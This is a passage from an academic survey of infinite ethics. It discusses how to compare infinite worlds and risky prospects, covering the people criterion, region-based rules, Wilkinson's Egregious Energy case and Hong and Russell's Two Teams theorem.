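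Incomparability of this kind would be very common. Counting by people can generally rank two worlds only if one is better for infinitely many people and the other is better for at most finitely many. Askell compares meeting this condition to two people tossing coins against each other forever and one winning only finitely many rounds.

The weak people criterion does little to change this. Askell shows that, when applied to worlds, it amounts to a modest extension of the Pareto principle plus the assumption that adding people with lives worth exactly zero makes a world neither better nor worse. It can therefore rank some worlds that contain different people. With some further assumptions, she proves that the criterion ranks every pair of worlds that can be ranked at all. But she thinks that those assumptions that concern transfers of well-being between people lack independent support. She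 concludes more generally that we must either give up one of the four original assumptions or accept that very few infinite worlds are comparable. She considers giving up any of the four highly undesirable, but grants that widespread incomparability creates serious puzzles for both consequentialists and their opponents.

These results concern worlds, whereas Arntzenius's rules compare acts, so the results do not directly reintroduce paralysis. Jonsson imagines a clinic that treats one patient a day forever and must choose between a treatment that works 90 per cent of the time and one that works 10 per cent. If the patients are the same either way, each gains 0.8 in expected value from the better treatment, and the weak people criterion, on Meacham's reading, favours it. Yet either choice will almost certainly leave infinitely many patients cured and infinitely many uncured, in a pattern that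 makes the outcomes incomparable. The better act then has no chance of producing a better outcome, which Jonsson counts as an objection to the view.

### Wilkinson's defence of regions

Wilkinson instead gives up the Pareto principle for persons. He allows a moral theory to leave exotic cases unranked but insists that it must rank the outcomes real agents choose between. He also thinks it must imply that letting every second person die is worse than letting every fifth die. Counting by region gives this result, because any stretch of ten people contains five deaths in the first case and two in the second.

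Arntzenius replies to complaints like Bostrom's that impartiality requires less than such critics suppose. If finitely many people swap levels of well-being, a region-based rule can treat the result as equally good. Only infinite rearrangements make a difference, and nobody who accepts a Pareto principle can ignore all of those. For example, a line of people might have well-being 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... or, with everyone in the same place, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, .... Each pattern is a rearrangement of the other, but the second is worse for infinitely many people and better for none. This is a good answer to the hotel case, but it is less convincing for Population Density, where the dense option makes every person worse off and nobody benefits from the rearrangement.

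Region-based rules also fail to compare options in ordinary cases. Wilkinson describes a family that will celebrate Christmas in the same house forever and is thinking of moving. The celebrations would be just as happy in the new house, so the options seem equally good. But a region that grows from near the old house reaches each year's celebration there slightly before it would reach the same year's celebration in the new house, so the two totals keep alternating between unequal and equal. This happens even if the family moves by only a millimetre. Wilkinson proposes a stronger rule to handle such cases.

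Relativity adds a difficulty, because observers moving at different speeds disagree about when events happen. In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, Wilkinson argues that existing rules of this kind therefore give rankings that vary with the observer, and that a modified rule can avoid this.

### People at times

Jonsson proposes a compromise in which the locations are "people at times", meaning whoever is born at a given time. Suppose a society can conserve a natural resource, giving successive generations (one person each, for simplicity) well-being of 2, 2, 2, 2, ..., or deplete it, giving them 2.1, 2.1, 1, 1, .... As Derek Parfit pointed out, such policies affect who is born, so the two futures will contain almost entirely different people. The weak people criterion then cannot rank them, because the result depends on the order in which we add people. If we add nine people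 from the depleted future for every one from the conserved future, depletion's running total stays higher, but other orders favour conservation. If we instead match people by time of birth, conservation leaves the first two generations worse off by 0.1 each and every later one better off by 1, so it is clearly better.

The proposal also avoids problems like Cain's, because it counts each life as a whole. In Jonsson's version of Cain's case, each person lives for two periods, the second of which is the next person's first. The first person has well-being of −2 and then 4, the second −8 and then 16, the third −32 and then 64, and so on. Every period is bad, with totals of −2, −4, −16, and so on, but every life is good, with totals of 2, 8, 32, and so on. Counting by people at times ranks this world above one in which everyone has 0.

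Bostrom's complaint applies here too, since he held that people's separation in time does not by itself justify letting time matter. Jonsson answers that some dependence on time follows from a view many people already accept, that it should make no moral difference if our choices happen to change who will exist. He admits that the proposal can conflict with the Pareto principle for persons. Suppose infinitely many frozen embryos will develop one at a time, and those born in even-numbered periods will have good lives. Changing the order can benefit one person and harm nobody, even though whoever is born in each period fares the same as before. Jonsson is willing to accept this because he thinks it matters that there are people with good lives, not who they are. He does not extend the proposal to acts that change how many people exist or when they are born. Matching people by time of birth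 also does not settle Population Density, where infinitely many people are alive at once.

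## When every person's prospects improve but every outcome is worse

In Jonsson's clinic, the weak people criterion favours an act that has no chance of producing a better outcome. Wilkinson's Egregious Energy case is more damaging, because Arntzenius's rules favour an act that is certain to produce a worse outcome. Switching between people and regions doesn't help, since the same people live in the same places whatever the agent does.

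### A prospect that is certain to turn out worse

Humanity has discovered a new energy source and must decide whether to use it. The source may take a while to get working, and the longer it takes, the more people it will benefit before the fuel runs out. Using it also causes pollution that harms everyone who lives after the fuel runs out. The harm shrinks over time but never ends, and humanity will exist forever.

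The table gives the change in each person's well-being compared with leaving the source alone. The people are in chronological order, in groups that double in size.

| Outcome | Probability | Person 1 | Persons 2–3 | Persons 4–7 | Persons 8–15 | ... | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | ... | −∞ |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | ... | −∞ |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 | ... | −∞ |
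| 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | ... | −∞ |
| ... | ... | ... | ... | ... | ... | ... | −∞ |
| Expected change | | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | ... | 2 |

In outcome 1, the first person gains 2 units. The next two people lose 1/2 each, the four after them lose 1/4 each, and so on. Each of these groups loses one unit in total, and there are infinitely many groups, so the total loss is infinite. Every other outcome also combines a finite gain with an infinite loss, so whatever happens, the world would have been better without the energy source.

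Yet every person has a positive expected gain. Persons 2 and 3, for example, each have a 1/4 chance of gaining 2 and a 1/2 chance of losing 1/2, for an expected gain of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The expected gains of the successive groups are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2. Since no term is negative, the order of the people makes no difference. All three of Arntzenius's rules therefore favour using the source, as does Meacham's direct difference taking.

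The conflict arises because the result depends on whether we first average over outcomes or add over people. If we first add along each row, every outcome's total is minus infinity, and so is the average of those totals. If we first average down each column, we get small positive numbers with a finite sum. In a finite table the two methods would always agree.

Suppose humanity ended after ten groups, or 1,023 people. Outcome 1 would then have a total of −7, outcome 2 a total of −4, and outcome 3 a total of +1. Later outcomes would be better, up to a 1 in 1,024 chance of gaining 1,024 units. The expected total would be about 1.998, so using the source would be a reasonable gamble, with roughly a 1/4 chance of doing good overall. With twenty groups, the chance of doing good falls to about 1/16, but the expected total stays close to 2. In the endless case, the chance of doing good is zero, yet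 Arntzenius's rules still give 2. In Bostrom's Example 7, the expanding-region rule gained support because its verdict matched the verdict for every sufficiently long finite life. Egregious Energy shows that such a match can mislead, because the gains that justify the gamble in every finite case don't exist in the infinite case.

### Wilkinson's objections and his alternative

Wilkinson finds it undeniable that a prospect is worse if all its outcomes are worse. He grants that some people will find it harder to accept making every individual's prospects worse, so he adds two arguments.

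One argument against using the source concerns the purpose of a decision rule. Aggregative consequentialists ultimately want outcomes with as much value as possible. They need a rule for uncertain choices because they usually don't know which act will produce such outcomes. In Egregious Energy they do know that leaving the source alone will turn out better, so a rule that recommends using it works against their aim.

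Wilkinson also argues that the ranking of prospects should depend on the ranking of worlds. In outcome 1, the first person's gain of 2 offsets the losses of the next two groups, so an outcome that leaves the first seven people unaffected and harms everyone else as before is equally good. We can do the same for every outcome, cancelling gains against later losses until only zeros and losses remain. Nobody then has any chance of gaining, so the expanding-region rule favours leaving the source alone, as do the cautious rules if they allow infinite sums. The verdict has reversed even though each outcome was replaced with an equally good one.

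This second argument has less force against someone who thinks individuals' prospects matter in their own right. The replacements leave the value of each outcome unchanged, but they remove every person's expected gain, which matters to someone who holds that view.

Wilkinson's alternative reverses Arntzenius's order of calculation. It adds up the differences between whole worlds first and takes the expected value afterwards. The first version of his rule has three steps:

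1. Choose one of the possible outcomes as a baseline.
2. For each outcome, add up the differences in value from the baseline over all locations. The sum must not depend on the order of adding.
3. For each act, multiply these sums by the probabilities of the outcomes and add the results. An act is at least as good as another if its result is at least as great.

For example, act A gives even odds of a world with values 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, ... or a world with values 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, .... Act B certainly leads to a world with 1 everywhere. If we take 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, ... as the baseline, A's better outcome scores 5, its worse outcome scores 0 and B's outcome scores 2. A's expected score is 2.5, so A is better. A is also better by Arntzenius's rules, because its expected value is 1/2 higher than B's at the third location and equal to B's everywhere else.

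In Egregious Energy, the natural baseline is the world without the energy source, which scores 0. Every outcome of using the source scores minus infinity, so the expected score of using it is also minus infinity. Under Wilkinson's rule, not using it is therefore better.

Wilkinson derives this version from three principles. The first ranks prospects with finite expected totals by ordinary expected value. Under the second, adding the same values to every outcome of two prospects does not change their ranking. Under the third, stochastic dominance, one prospect is at least as good as another if, for every possible world, it is at least as likely to produce that world or a better one.

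When gains and losses are both infinite, the rule can fail to rank options. For example, it cannot rank leaving infinitely many people at welfare level 2 against a gamble that puts them all at 3 or all at 1. A second version of the rule compares the sizes of the steps between worlds. The step from 1 to 2 for everyone is as large as the step from 2 to 3, so the agent should decline the gamble if the chance of everyone ending up at 3 is only 1/3. Arntzenius's expanding-region rule gives the same answer.

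### Why Arntzenius's verdict has something to be said for it

Arntzenius does not seem to have published a reply, although Wilkinson thanks him for comments on the paper. The best defence available to Arntzenius is ex ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect which is better for every person is better overall. If a higher expected value is better for a person, everyone who will ever live has a reason to want the energy source, and an agent who leaves it alone makes all their prospects worse.

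This defence suits the weak people criterion better than the expanding-region rule. In Population Density, that rule required an act certain to make everyone worse off, so its supporters cannot consistently appeal to a principle about what is better for every person.

The defence also assumes that people should maximise their expected well-being. Person 8 has a 1/16 chance of gaining 2 and a 7/8 chance of losing 1/8. People much later in the sequence are almost certain to lose a little and have only a tiny chance of gaining. A risk-averse person, or one who ignores very small probabilities, could refuse the energy source for their own sake. The source would then not be better for everyone, so ex ante Pareto would not apply.

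### Two Teams

Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, construct a case that avoids this complication. A hotel has infinitely many guests, divided into a Red Team and a Blue Team. Each team consists of ever larger groups, with 2 people in the first, 16 in the second, 512 in the third and 2^(n²) in the nth. The owner can run either of two games in which the prize is a cake:

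- **One Team Wins.** The owner flips a coin to choose a team, then flips a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n flips, everyone in group n of the chosen team gets a cake.
- **Both Teams Can Win.** The owner does not choose a team, but again flips a coin until it lands heads. If the first flip is heads, nobody gets anything. If the first heads comes on flip n + 1, everyone in group n of both teams gets a cake.

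A guest in group 3 has a 1/16 chance of a cake in either game. In One Team Wins, the guest's team must be chosen (1/2) and the first heads must come on flip 3 (1/8). In Both Teams Can Win, the first heads must come on flip 4 (1/16). Every other guest's chances are also equal across the two games. The games are therefore equally good for each person, whatever their attitude to risk, so ex ante Pareto implies that the games are equally good overall.

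The number of cakes depends only on when the first heads comes up.

| First heads on flip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Cakes in One Team Wins | 2 | 16 | 512 | 65,536 |
| Cakes in Both Teams Can Win | 0 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |

One Team Wins produces more cakes however the coins land. If more cakes are better, statewise dominance implies it is the better game, so the two principles conflict.

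The conflict would disappear in a finite hotel. If each team had only three groups and the first heads came on flip 4, Both Teams Can Win would produce 1,024 cakes and One Team Wins none. With infinitely many groups, there is always a larger group to keep One Team Wins ahead.

Arntzenius's rules do not rank One Team Wins higher, because each person's expected value is the same in both games. The first version of Wilkinson's rule does not distinguish between the games either, since the expected number of cakes is infinite in both. However, the principle of stochastic dominance behind his rule favours One Team Wins.

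### Four principles that cannot all be true

Hong and Russell prove that the problem does not depend on cakes, on adding up well-being or on expected value. They combine ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance with two weak principles about compensation. Both compensation principles start from a baseline for each person, which can be a pretty good life.

Interpersonal compensation concerns trade-offs between people. Whatever a finite group could receive instead of its baseline, a finite group of other people could receive something that would be better overall. Stochastic compensation concerns a single person's chances. If someone would receive a good in one event, some good would be at least as valuable to them in another event that is at least as likely.

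The theorem is that these four principles are inconsistent. The proof builds a pair of prospects like the two games, using interpersonal compensation to make one better in every state and stochastic compensation to make the other at least as good for every person. The proof does not require a common scale of well-being, and it allows for aversion to risk, concern for equality and many ways of discounting small probabilities.

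Hong and Russell list Arntzenius and Bostrom among those who give up statewise dominance, because their methods use only the expected value at each location and so cannot distinguish two games that give everyone the same chances. The classification fits the weak people criterion, but the expanding-region rule also violates ex ante Pareto, as Population Density shows. Hong and Russell regard the loss of statewise dominance as devastating. They think the point of evaluating prospects is to achieve better outcomes, so a theory that misranks prospects even when we know which will turn out better is "changing the subject".

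Giving up stochastic compensation means ignoring some possibilities, such as long runs of tails, because they are strange as well as improbable. Take a guest in One Team Wins who belongs to the last group whose chance of a prize is still taken seriously. Another game could offer this guest twice the chance of a hundred cakes, but only after a slightly longer run of tails. Because this view ignores the longer run, it implies that the smaller chance of one cake is better for the guest.

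Without interpersonal compensation, broadly two options remain. One is to give people unequal weights that shrink towards zero, so that the total stays finite. Some small benefit to one person then outweighs the greatest possible benefit to infinitely many others. The other option is to deny that gains to some people can make up for losses to others. On that view, saving a drowning child would not make the world better if it muddied the rescuer's shoes.

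Wilkinson's approach gives up ex ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect which is better for everyone is better overall, but it can keep the corresponding principle about outcomes. Reducing everyone's risk of the same harm can then make things worse, and supporters of the approach have to explain when this happens.

The theorem weakens Wilkinson's objection, because any rival to Arntzenius's theory must also give up something attractive. The objection keeps some force because the loss is more serious for some theories than for others. Someone who values the total only because they care about each person may prefer to keep ex ante Pareto. Statewise dominance is harder to give up for a theory that evaluates acts by the total value of the world, because without it the theory can recommend an act that is certain to do worse by its own standard.

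In the more recent *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk describes two plans for helping an infinite row of people in danger. Plan A starts with the first person in the row and plan B with the second. The first person is certain to survive under A and certain to die under B, and everyone else is twice as likely to survive under A. Yet both plans have a 1/3 chance of saving one person, a 2/9 chance of saving two, a 4/27 chance of saving four, and so on. Kowalczyk suggests in response that "better" has no determinate meaning in such cases. On this view, Arntzenius's way of comparing acts and Wilkinson's would be equally legitimate extensions of a concept that we learned from finite cases. Arntzenius would then have made no outright error, but an agent who had to choose would still have no answer. Kowalczyk also acknowledges the worry that this view would make many disputes in infinite ethics merely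 verbal.

*Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) argues that if we are rational and want only what is best for each of infinitely many people, we must care about some of them more than others. It concludes that if ethics is built on what is good for individuals, value must be relative to the agent. This more radical conclusion would mean giving up the impartial standpoint that Bostrom and Arntzenius were both trying to preserve.

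### When the conflict affects real choices

Suppose an agent's options differ only within one fixed finite region, and the expected values there are finite. Only finitely many locations then matter, so we get the same answer whether we add over locations or outcomes first. The famine relief case is like this if the relief can affect only people within such a region.

The two orders of adding are guaranteed to agree if the expected total size of the effects is finite, counting gains and losses alike as positive. In One Team Wins, the expected number of cakes is 1 + 4 + 64 + ..., which is infinite. The two orders can disagree even when each outcome has only finite effects. Every outcome of Two Teams produces finitely many cakes, but no finite group includes everyone who might get one. The conflict can also arise without an infinite universe. Kowalczyk gives a version in which the population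 is certain to be finite but infinitely many possible people have some chance of existing.

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that we may reason as if only the part of the universe we can affect existed, provided our options give the same probability of each level of value at all but finitely many locations. They think most of our choices come close to meeting this condition. The effects of our actions cannot travel faster than light, and the universe seems to be heading for "heat death", a state in which life as we know it is impossible, so we can affect only a finite region.

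After heat death, random fluctuations might keep producing conscious brains forever. Our acts may affect which of these "Boltzmann brains" come to exist, but nobody can predict how, so the probabilities at each location are the same whatever we do. Arntzenius's approach therefore lets us ignore them. The first version of Wilkinson's rule is harder to apply here, because two outcomes may contain different brains at infinitely many locations, and the sum of the differences may be undefined.

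However, ignoring locations with equal probabilities is not neutral between ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance. Tarsney and Wilkinson base this policy on a principle that adds up differences in probability, weighted by value, and they describe the principle as compatible with either requirement. In Two Teams, all these differences are zero, so the principle ranks the two games as equally good, which ex ante Pareto requires and statewise dominance forbids.

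Some improbable hypotheses also imply that we could predictably affect infinitely many locations. Our descendants might create new universes, or build computers that perform infinitely many operations and simulate infinitely many minds. Anything that makes humanity more likely to survive this century would then slightly raise the chance that those minds exist. Evidential decision theory can also make infinitely many locations relevant to our choices, because it counts what an act is evidence for as well as what it causes. In an infinite universe with infinitely many near-copies of us, our choices are evidence about what all of them will do.

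In some of these cases, the options are easy to rank. Suppose an act raises the chance that an endless population exists from 50 to 51 per cent, and everyone in it would have a life worth 1. The act adds 0.01 of expected value at each location, so it is better. But if half the lives would be worth 1 and the other half −1, the act adds 0.01 at infinitely many locations and subtracts 0.01 at infinitely many others. The cautious rules then don't rank the options, though the expanding-region rule may.

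Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that simple principles can handle a choice like what to eat for breakfast, which may not change the probability that humanity survives. The hard cases are more likely to arise in decisions that affect humanity's survival or the values of future societies. Even a tiny probability of infinite effects matters in those decisions, because any rule that extends expected value to infinite worlds will tend to rank an infinite improvement above every finite one.
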